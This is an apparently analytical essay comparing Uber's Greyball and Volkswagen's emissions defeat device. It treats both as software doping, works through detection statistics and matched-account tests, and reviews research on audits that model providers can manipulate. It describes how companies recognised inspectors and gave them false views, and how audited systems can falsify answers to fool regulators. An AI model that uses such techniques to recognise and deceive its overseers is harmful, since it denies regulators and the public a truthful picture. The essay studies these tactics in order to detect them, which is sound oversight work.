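Suppose that p is an inspector's tagged account, p′ is an ordinary rider's account, and i is a request for a ride from outside the concert hall. The ordinary rider may or may not get a ride, because drivers sometimes cancel on anybody. The inspector never gets one if the tag works. Since a request could fail for either of them, a single failure did not prove that an account was tagged. The two sets of possible outcomes differ only because the ordinary rider's includes getting a ride. Greyball therefore fails the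 definition if Uber should have treated the two accounts alike.

Volkswagen's software meets this definition because the definition covers only standard inputs. Those are the inputs of the laboratory test, and all the cars behaved properly on them. To catch such cases, D'Argenio and colleagues add a stricter requirement, that a program be "robustly clean", which means that when an input is close to a standard one, the output must also be close to the standard output. A contract between the manufacturer and the other party has to specify how close.

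They illustrate this with a toy engine. At accelerator setting t, the engine injects a dose D of a fluid that reduces emissions, and it emits t³/(2D). An honest engine always injects t², so it emits t/2. A doped engine does the same up to t = 1, the range that the test covers, but above that it injects only t, so it emits t²/2.

| Accelerator setting | Honest engine emits | Doped engine emits |
|---|---|---|
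| 1 (in the test) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (outside the test) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose the contract allows emissions at these two settings to differ by at most 1. The honest engine's emissions differ by 0.5 and the doped engine's by 1.5, so only the doped engine fails. No measurement at or below t = 1 could have distinguished the two engines.

The definitions also distinguish the ordinary uses of Greyball that Uber listed in its defence from its use against inspectors. D'Argenio and colleagues allow a printer maker to add a new file format that only its own cartridges support, as long as standard documents still print with any compatible cartridge. Similarly, showing an Uber employee an experimental button or a rider a promotion gives them something extra without stopping anyone else from ordering a car, whereas greyballing an inspector takes away that basic service.

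The definitions of software doping do not specify which accounts Uber should have treated alike, because that depends on the contract. A printer may reject a cartridge that really is incompatible, and Uber argued, in effect, that inspectors were incompatible because they violated its terms of service. Hiding cars from a violent attacker also gives two accounts different answers to the same request, so it counts as doping unless the contract excludes the attacker. People who accept the same definition can still disagree about Greyball because they disagree about which accounts the contract covers.

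Barthe and colleagues leave intent out of their formal treatment because it is hard to establish. They give the example of iPhones that stopped working after unauthorised repairs, a failure that looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. Intent is much easier to establish for Greyball, because Gore-Coty and other managers wrote down what they wanted users and officials to believe.

### What each company had to know

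Volkswagen could detect an emissions test without information about any person, because its cars already had sensors and the regulations described the test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls it a "trivial software engineering task" to identify the test's peculiarities and turn off the exhaust cleaning the rest of the time.

Tests are even rarer among car journeys than officials are among Uber's riders, but Volkswagen did not have a worse base-rate problem, because ordinary journeys almost never look like tests. Suppose one journey in a million is a test, and one ordinary journey in ten million looks like one (both numbers are invented). In ten million journeys, the software would correctly identify ten tests and make about one mistake. In the invented city described earlier, flagging people who opened and closed the app near government offices picked out about 25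 ordinary riders for every official.

Uber could not identify inspectors from a published regulation, so it collected personal information, such as where people opened the app and who had issued their payment cards. The security technologist Bruce Schneier therefore treated Greyball as a form of surveillance in *Uber Uses Ubiquitous Surveillance to Identify and Block Regulators*. Volkswagen's method raised none of the same privacy questions because it detected tests from data such as the angle of the steering wheel, which does not reveal where the driver works.

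Uber also needed more people than Volkswagen did. Once Volkswagen's engineers had written the software to detect a test, it worked without further decisions in every laboratory that used the same procedure. Uber's staff had to identify inspectors in each new city, and again whenever an inspector bought a new phone. That was a lot of work to block a few dozen people, and it meant that more employees knew about the program and could talk to a reporter.

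The number of people involved also affects who can plausibly take the blame. In October 2015 Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. Prosecutors later charged senior managers too, but Horn's claim was conceivable because a few engineers can write code that detects a test. Uber could hardly have blamed Greyball on a few engineers, because it had a playbook for managers in many countries.

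### Who suffers from the mistakes

If Volkswagen's software mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car ran cleaner than usual. The owner might have had to refill a tank of fluid sooner, but everyone else benefited. If the software failed to recognize a test, the car might fail, and Volkswagen would have to explain why. The software did harm when it worked correctly, because people near traffic breathed the extra pollution from ordinary drives.

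Uber's mistakes could leave people who weren't inspectors without a ride. Some signals, such as a cheap phone, would also affect poor riders more than others. Christian Sandvig, who studies the internet at the University of Michigan, told Hackett that greyballing reminded him of redlining, in which banks refused loans to certain groups, especially minorities. Portland found no sign of redlining by Uber. But a company that uses personal data to choose its customers can discriminate against groups, even by accident, which an engine computer that reads only its sensors cannot do.

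When Greyball worked as Uber intended, the harm was less direct than Volkswagen's. An inspector wasted an evening, and the city missed a chance to check whether a driver was insured. Greyball could lead to physical harm only if it prevented an inspection that would have stopped a dangerous driver or car, and nobody has identified such a case.

### Where the software ran

The evidence against Volkswagen was in the cars it sold. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that two Volkswagen diesels emitted far more pollution on the road than the law allowed. Anyone who doubted the result could find another car of the same model and repeat the drive. Owners could also examine the software. Felix Domke, a security researcher, extracted the code from his own Volkswagen's engine computer and presented his findings at a conference in December 2015.

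Uber kept Greyball on its own servers, so an inspector who examined the app on his phone would have found an ordinary copy. Barthe and colleagues warn that doping is harder to deal with when software runs remotely, because users have little or no control over it. When Portland investigated in 2017, it could no longer repeat its inspectors' requests of December 2014 under the same conditions, because Uber had removed the tags two years earlier.

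Manufacturers rarely let outsiders read their code, so *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends black-box testing, in which investigators choose the inputs and observe the outputs. This suits a car, because investigators can keep it and repeat the test a month later. An app that depends on a server may behave differently even an hour later if the company has changed something.

After the Volkswagen scandal, *Volkswagen and Cheating Software* (Schneier, 2015) called for better verification of software and more public transparency. Publishing the code would have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the test conditions were written into the program. With Greyball, it would have revealed only half of the scheme, because the list of tagged accounts was not part of the code. Hackett reported that Calo wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to look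 into companies' internal systems instead of relying on the documents they publish.

The location of the software also determined how quickly the companies could remove it. California's air regulator rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan for its 2-litre diesels in January 2016. According to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, the regulator and the EPA did not approve a remedy for the newest of those engines until January 2017, almost 16 months after the notice of violation. That May, Volkswagen was still revising its 21-page repair instructions for dealers, *2.0L TDI Engine (GEN 3) Emissions Control Software* (2017). Deleting the switch would not have been enough, because the engine then had to work acceptably with its emissions controls running. Owners also had to bring in their cars.

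Uber could remove a tag without touching anyone's phone, which made it easier to correct the practice but also to hide it. The company could restore the true map when investigators arrived and bring back the false one after they left. Nothing suggests that Uber did this in Portland, and Sullivan's warning about enforcing the ban implied that removing every official's tag would have been slower than removing one.

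### Changing the test or hiding the tester

An authority can defeat software like Volkswagen's by changing the test. Even before the scandal, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) allowed the EPA to look for cheating by testing a car in any conditions that drivers might reasonably meet in normal use. Days after it accused Volkswagen, the agency told manufacturers that it was adding such checks to its usual tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The EPA's staff could do this without disguising themselves, because they only had to drive in a way the software would not recognize as a test.

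To get around Greyball, a tagged inspector in Portland had to keep Uber from knowing who he was or find a driver without using the app, as the city's officers later did at the airport. Changing the route or the time of day would not have helped him.

Hiding the tester is also harder to sustain than hiding the test. An inspector who cites a driver reveals himself, because the driver can tell Uber which passenger it was. The Munich official's successful rides may have given him away. A carmaker can also learn from a surprise test, but by then its customers are driving cars with the old software, and the company has to update those cars without attracting attention.

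### What the law prohibited

Emissions law had a name for what Volkswagen did. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for cars start with the "auxiliary emission control device", which is any element of design that senses speed, temperature or some other parameter in order to adjust the emissions controls. Software counts as an element of design. Such a device is a "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal use. There are four exceptions:

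- the official tests substantially include those conditions;
- the car needs the device to protect it against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device is for emergency vehicles, such as ambulances, which must not lose power on the way to a patient.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for heavy vehicles are almost the same.

The EPA could establish that a car had a defeat device from what its software did, without proving why somebody had written it. This was possible because the definition does not mention cheating, or require the software to recognise a test or the manufacturer to intend anything.

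Carmakers also had to list these devices when they applied for approval, and to justify any that weakened the controls. The EPA's notice accused Volkswagen of leaving its software off the list. If a similar rule had applied to Uber, the company would have had to tell each city that it could show chosen riders a false map, and explain why. Uber might have been granted an exception to protect drivers from attackers, as carmakers are to protect an engine, but it probably would not have asked for one to use the false map on inspectors.

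Regulators had learned to write such rules from earlier cases. In 1998 seven manufacturers of heavy diesel engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over engines that ran clean in the official test but polluted more on the highway. Cities had no comparable experience with ride-hailing apps. In 2014 most were still applying taxi laws whose drafters had no reason to regulate what a passenger saw on a phone, and Portland did not explicitly ban blocking officials until April 2015.

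The emissions definition covers a product that performs worse in normal use than in a test. Greyball interfered with the inspection and left the service for most riders alone, so copying that definition into a taxi code would not have solved the problem. A city needed a rule about what companies show to officials.

Portland's current ban on altering what enforcement staff see would cover a tag on an inspector's account, whatever the company's reason. The City of Portland's *Chapter Applies to All Companies, Drivers, and Vehicles* also prohibits companies from altering their apps "for the purpose of thwarting or interfering with" enforcement. That could cover a geofence that blocked everyone near a government building, whether or not they worked there, but the city would have to prove that purpose.

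A broader amendment, drafted in the Washington State Legislature's 2017–18 session, would have prohibited any "deceptive, manipulative, or coordinated practice" that a ride-hailing company used to evade the authorities, with or without its app. That would have included telling drivers to circle the block, as Uber's staff proposed in Brussels. The penalty was a six-month suspension of the company's permit, far harsher than Portland's fine of $1,250 for a first violation. But "manipulative" is vaguer than anything in the emissions rules, and companies would have fought over it in court.

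Volkswagen paid far more than Uber did. According to the EPA, Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in June 2016, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Portland imposed no fine for Greyball. The difference is partly due to the lack of a clear rule in 2014, but Volkswagen had also sold hundreds of thousands of illegal cars in the United States and had to compensate the buyers.

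A clear rule did not stop Volkswagen either. The ban on defeat devices and the EPA's power to vary its tests were both in force while the company sold the cars. It got away with the software for years because the routine tests remained predictable.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone could object that this distinction is artificial, since both programs changed their output because the authorities were watching. If c and a are combined into one variable s that describes everything about the observation, both systems have the form y = g(x, s). The requirement that a program be robustly clean already covers both, since D'Argenio and colleagues apply it to changes in the parameter and the input together. Uber also relied on conditions, because a geofence depends on location. A car with satellite navigation could similarly be programmed to run clean at a testing laboratory's address.

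The objection is right that there are cases in between, and some of them were Uber's own ideas.

| Measure | What the output depends on | What an inspector could change |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's switch | Driving conditions | The way the car is driven |
| Geofence proposed in Denmark | Location, unless Uber had cleared the person | Where he stands |
| Block on new users in Brussels | Whether the account is new | Use an established account |
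| Greyball tag | The account Uber has linked to him | Use an account Uber has not linked to him |

The Danish geofence would have worked much like Volkswagen's switch, except that Uber could have exempted particular people, making the output g(x, c, a). The block on new users in Brussels is also hard to classify, because account age is a property of the account but reveals very little about its holder.

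But when Uber used a geofence only to find officials, as Isaac describes, their location stopped mattering once an employee had tagged them. A tagged inspector could have walked around Portland all night without seeing a real car in the app.

Combining c and a into one variable is mathematically harmless, but it discards the information an inspector needs most. If he knows only that the app's output depends on whether the app is being observed, he cannot tell whether to move to another street or borrow another phone.

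The distinction matters much less for deciding whether a company deceived the authorities. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Hackett that Greyball was a deliberate attempt to "thwart—not just evade" law enforcement, and compared it to sprays that hide a car's licence plate. The spray is less like Greyball than Volkswagen's software is, because it works against every camera, whoever operates it. But a driver who sprays his plate, a carmaker that detects a test and a company that tags an inspector are all trying to hide what they are doing from officials, and a legislature could reasonably prohibit all three.

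## How an inspector can detect a false view

An inspector who can't get a ride may have a tagged account, or several drivers may simply have been unwilling to take him. To tell which, he can repeat the request, compare his account with someone else's, or look for evidence that the company doesn't control.

### What four cancellations can prove

Portland's specialist lost four drivers in half an hour in December 2014. How suspicious that was depends on how often drivers cancelled on everyone else. If an ordinary rider's request fails with probability p, and failures are independent, four requests in a row fail with probability p⁴. If p is 0.1, that probability is 1 in 10,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. If p is 0.5, it is 1 in 16, and many ordinary riders would have had the same experience. Uber had launched in Portland that day and its drivers risked heavy fines, so p may well have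 been high.

The inspector should also consider how likely a tag was before he requested any cars. Suppose he puts it at 1 in 100, and a tagged account never gets a car. If p is the chance that a request from an untagged account fails, four failures multiply the odds of a tag by 1/p⁴. At p = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 100 to 1. At p = 0.5, they rise only to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%.

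If ordinary riders often fail to get a car, an inspector needs to make more requests to detect a false view. One account in Portland made 26 of the 29 requests that Uber later admitted refusing. Even if ordinary riders had failed to get a car four times out of five, the probability of 26 independent failures in a row would have been about 1 in 330. If the city's officers had recorded every attempt, they could have ruled out bad luck in 2014.

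The inspectors could not have ruled out a shared cause, such as drivers who had heard that inspectors were outside the concert hall. Suppose p, the chance that a request fails, is 0.1 on half of all evenings and 0.5 on the other half, when drivers are nervous. The average is 0.3, which would put the chance of four failures at 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 123. But the chance of four failures on a random evening is actually (0.1⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2, or about 1 in 32.

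The rider's name can also be a shared cause of repeated cancellations. For *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, researchers sent passengers in Seattle and Boston to hail nearly 1,500 rides on controlled routes. In Boston, each passenger had two profiles, one with a stereotypically white name and one with a stereotypically African American name, according to Stanford News (2016). The Cato Institute reported that UberX drivers cancelled on 4.9% of riders with white-sounding names and 10.1% of the others. At those rates, four cancellations in a row would be about 18 times as likely for a rider with an African American-sounding name, even with no tag on either account.

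### Comparing two accounts

In a matched-account test, the inspector does not need to know p. Two people stand in the same place and request the same ride at nearly the same time, one from an official's account and the other from an account that Uber has no reason to connect with the city. They repeat this on several evenings. The results might look like this:

| 12 pairs of requests (invented numbers) | Ordinary account got a ride | Ordinary account got no ride |
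|---|---|---|
| Official's account got a ride | 0 | 0 |
| Official's account got no ride | 8 | 4 |

In four pairs neither account got a ride, which suggests that cars were scarce. The inspector sets these pairs aside because they are not evidence of unequal treatment. In each of the other eight, exactly one account got a ride. If Uber treated the accounts alike, each was equally likely to get it, so the chance that the ordinary account got all eight rides would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which is valid even for small samples.

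A tag that sometimes fails is harder to detect. If the official had got one of the eight rides, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance would be (1 + 8)/256, or 3.5%. With two rides it would be 14.5%, so the result would be weak evidence of a tag.

A shortage of cars slows the test but doesn't bias it. If the tag always works, a pair is informative whenever the ordinary rider gets a car, which happens with probability 1 − p. The inspector needs an average of about eight pairs to collect seven informative ones when p = 0.1, and 14 when p = 0.5.

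Comparing the maps shown to different accounts is quicker than ordering rides, and it doesn't waste drivers' time. Chen and colleagues did this with Uber before Greyball became public. They ran 43 accounts from one random spot for an hour, then repeated the test over several days in different places. Every account received the same cars, waiting times and price multipliers. Each car in the server's reply had its own ID, so an inspector with the right software could compare two lists car by car. If ordinary accounts always match, even one lasting difference is strong evidence of a false view.

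A difference between what two accounts show does not prove deception, because it may come from a bug. In April 2015 Uber began sending different surge prices to users in the same area at the same time, and its engineers told Chen and colleagues that this was a bug. An inspector would need to repeat the comparison and check that the official's account was consistently the one with missing cars.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether Uber had detected their accounts and fed them false data. They thought it "much more plausible" that Uber would have banned them. They could not have known that Gore-Coty preferred greyballing to bans. Agreement among the 43 accounts could not rule out that all of them were receiving the same false map. The cars came and went over the day as human drivers would, which was better evidence that the data was real.

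### What can spoil the match

The test works only if Uber doesn't link the two accounts. If the inspector logs in to both on one phone, Uber could connect them through the device number, as it did with fraudsters. Two payment cards from the same city department could also link them. If Uber then tagged both accounts, both would show the same false map, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong. The test could fail in the same way beside a police station if Uber has drawn a geofence there like those its staff proposed in Denmark.

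Other differences between the testers cause false alarms. A new account may do worse than an established one, as it would have in Brussels when Uber blocked new users. Whoever orders first may take the only car nearby, so the testers should toss a coin each time to decide who goes first. They should also use similar names, because a name can suggest a passenger's race, and African American passengers in Seattle waited up to 35% longer. Slow pickups alone are therefore weak evidence that a company has recognised an inspector.

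Drivers may also recognise the inspector's face. To check, the two testers can swap phones halfway through. If the same phone keeps failing after the swap, the cause is probably the account or the device. If the inspector still has failures with the other phone, drivers probably recognise the inspector.

### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) study a more general form of this difficulty. They ask whether a customer of a remote service could detect a false explanation for a decision, like that of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

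A service can divide what it knows about a customer into features it may legitimately use, x₁, and features it wants to hide, x₂. It makes its real decision C(x₁, x₂), then invents a rule C′ that uses only x₁ and gives the same answer for this customer, and presents C′ as the reason. A customer who sees only one answer cannot detect this, because such a rule always exists. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on x₁ would fit. An inspector who sees an empty map is in the same position, because a shortage of drivers would explain it as well as a Greyball tag would.

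Two customers have a better chance of detecting a false view if they compare answers. If they have the same x₁ but get different answers, they form what Le Merrer and Trédan call an "incoherent pair", which an honest rule based only on x₁ cannot produce. Every rule that depends on x₂ has at least one such pair, so a tester who could try every combination would eventually find one.

Le Merrer and Trédan tried this test on neural networks they had trained to judge credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers. Swapping one sensitive feature between customers, such as age or sex, changed the decision in only 0.27% to 2.27% of cases. Swapping four at once changed it in 4.25%. They calculated that a tester would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one, but those totals correspond to 99.9% confidence. By the usual formula, ln(0.01)/ln(1 −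 r) for a rate of change r, 99% confidence takes about 107 pairs at 4.25% and 1,704 at 0.27%. A service could also stop many testers from finishing by limiting how many queries each user may send.

Greyball should have been easier to catch than a system that blocks only a few requests in a hundred, because a working tag blocked every request and an inspector would know which feature to vary. But their argument assumes that the service always gives the same answer to the same input. Ride requests can fail by chance, so an inspector has to repeat the comparison, as in the table above.

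### Audits that the audited company can manipulate

Later researchers have mostly studied regulators who check whether a program that screens loan or job applicants treats two groups alike. The usual measure is the gap between the rates at which the groups receive a favourable decision. In Greyball's case, the groups would be officials and ordinary riders, and the favourable decision would be a ride.

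A company that knows which queries come from the regulator can close this gap by falsifying only a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 queries, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, so a company that is one percentage point over the limit has to falsify only two answers.

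Regulators often query a special interface that the company has built for them. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that a regulator who relies on that interface alone cannot detect falsified answers that meet the legal threshold, no matter how many queries they send. The researchers propose comparing the interface's answers with what ordinary users see. In a simulation with income data, they checked 127 of 750 queries this way and detected the manipulation 70% of the time, even though they had to guess people's gender from their first names.

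That method would have failed against Greyball because it assumes that the company does not target the auditor in the ordinary app, and Uber targeted regulators there. The method could still work if the regulator collected the users' view from people Uber could not identify.

Another defence is for the auditor to know some of the right answers in advance. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this is useless if the company also has the auditor's data, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. Keeping the data private helps, but in their experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Larger audits reduced the hidden gap to zero for one easy task, recognising a smile, but some of the gap remained for the other tasks even with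 up to 5,000 queries. For an inspector, the private data would be his own count of the Uber cars on a street, made without the app.

Godinot and colleagues hide the regulator's questions instead. The company must answer a large set of queries in advance. The regulator then retrieves a smaller set of answers, and cryptography conceals which ones he took. He also includes some queries whose true answers he knows. In a test with records of American criminal defendants, a company that wanted to hide half of the gap between racial groups had to falsify 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the regulator's chance of catching it rose from 68% to 90%. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8%, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Officials make up far less than 8% of Uber's riders, so a regulator would have to include them deliberately.

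This approach works better for maps and records than for rides. Uber could commit in advance to what it would show a thousand accounts at a given moment, but it always knows which account has ordered a car.

Several cities could also pool their results, but a participant might be dishonest. Uber, for example, planned to have employees join the Brussels mystery shoppers under false names. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) report that two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones were enough to make an unfair program appear fair. To prevent this, the researchers had auditors report in rounds and gave less weight to those whose reports were inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Clearly unfair programs then never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. But the researchers assume that the company cannot tell auditors from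 ordinary users and that dishonest auditors do not coordinate, as employees of one company surely would.

### How Meta prepared for Japanese regulators' searches

A company can mislead regulators without knowing who they are if it can predict what they will look for. Reuters (2025) used internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to describe such a case.

In 2024 Japanese regulators were worried about scam advertisements on both platforms, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Its staff knew that regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams.

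Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking advertisements from both the library and the platforms. The documents described the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days.

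A prominent legislator, Takayuki Kobayashi, said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Reuters did not establish that the clean-up caused that decision, and the responsible ministry declined to comment. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and compiled lists for each country of keywords that regulators might search for.

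Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its systems. He said fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and called verification "not a silver bullet". He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

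Stone is right that deleting these advertisements protected people who would otherwise have seen them. But the regulators were using their searches to estimate how common scams were across the platforms. Suppose, for illustration, that the platforms carry 10,000 scam advertisements and the searches regulators are expected to run find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would reduce scam advertisements by 5%, but the regulators would see a 100% drop. The drop in users' reports is better evidence for Meta because it doesn't depend on the library, but the figure comes from Meta and doesn't separate Japan from other countries.

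Godinot and colleagues use this case to motivate their method and write that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used. Reuters reported, slightly differently, that Meta identified the most popular searches among the library's Japanese users and believed regulators were running them. If so, a regulator would have gained nothing by searching under a false name. As with Volkswagen's cars, they would have needed to change the test, for example by searching for unexpected words or drawing advertisements at random.

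### Choosing a remedy

No single remedy would have worked against both companies.

| Remedy | Refusing tagged inspectors | Sending inspectors better drivers | Cleaning up expected searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced identities | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | No help |
| Physical checks | Only if officers also check the map | Can reveal it, with enough checks | Do not apply |
| Access to logs | Can reveal it, if the logs are complete | Can reveal it, if they record how the company chose drivers | Can reveal it, with a random sample of advertisements |
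| Informants | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Duty not to treat officials differently | Prohibits it | Prohibits it, if broadly worded | Does not cover it, since everyone gets the same results |

**Unannounced identities** are the most direct way to counter tagging, but they take work to maintain. Chen and colleagues needed a credit card for each of their 43 accounts. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) recommends that auditors behave like normal users in every observable way, including their timing. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers rented 100 home internet connections to make test accounts look American, and matched each account's language and time zone to its apparent location. A ride-hailing account also needs a believable trip history,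 and an officer who uses it to cite a driver may expose it.

Inspectors could instead borrow the accounts of ordinary residents, which already look genuine. But *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that audits with real users are hard to scale, and that auditors cannot vary a real person's history to see what difference it makes. It proposes having AI agents operate artificial accounts. Agents could compare the maps shown in the app continuously, but a person would still have to take any ride.

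**Physical checks** such as Portland's at the airport do not depend on an account, but they take officers' time and miss refused requests. They would be more useful if an officer also opened the app next to an available driver and checked whether that car appeared on the map. At the time of Chen and colleagues' study, the app should have shown the car if it was among the eight nearest, so the check would have worked better on a quiet street than in a crowded airport lot. The driver would have to cooperate, which is unlikely if his work is illegal.

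**Access to logs** can reveal tags that no inspector has noticed, but the company usually prepares the records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can select a sample that looks representative and fair even when its full records are unfair. It recommends that auditors keep the right to see all the data and use large samples, but warns that some manipulation can still escape detection. Officers can also check a log against their own notes. If Uber had randomly left out a fifth of its refusals, and officers had written down ten, the chance that at least one of the ten was missing from the log would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Uber could defeat this check by including every refusal that it expected officials to remember.

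Source code leaves similar gaps if it comes without its settings, such as Uber's list of tagged accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network from outside using part of its code, lists questions the auditors could not resolve without X's engineers or undisclosed settings.

**Protecting informants** costs a city little, and internal information exposed both Greyball and Meta's clean-up. But officials cannot control when a leak happens, and the one about Greyball came too late to help Portland's inspectors in 2014. Even if a city offers confidentiality, an employee may reasonably fear that the company will identify them.

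A rule against treating officials differently, such as Portland's ban on blocking them, is very easy to enact, but it does not reveal violations. If the rule made an exception for software tests or fraud prevention, a company could argue that the exception covered its conduct, but a rule without exceptions could prohibit harmless experiments.

A city with a small budget would probably get the best value from keeping a written record of every failed request, using a few accounts that the company cannot link to officials, and penalizing the company if it repeatedly treats those accounts differently from officials' accounts. Officers could make a dozen paired requests, one from each kind of account, in a few evenings. That would be enough to expose tagging as thorough as Uber's in Portland, but not a scheme that interfered with only an occasional inspection.
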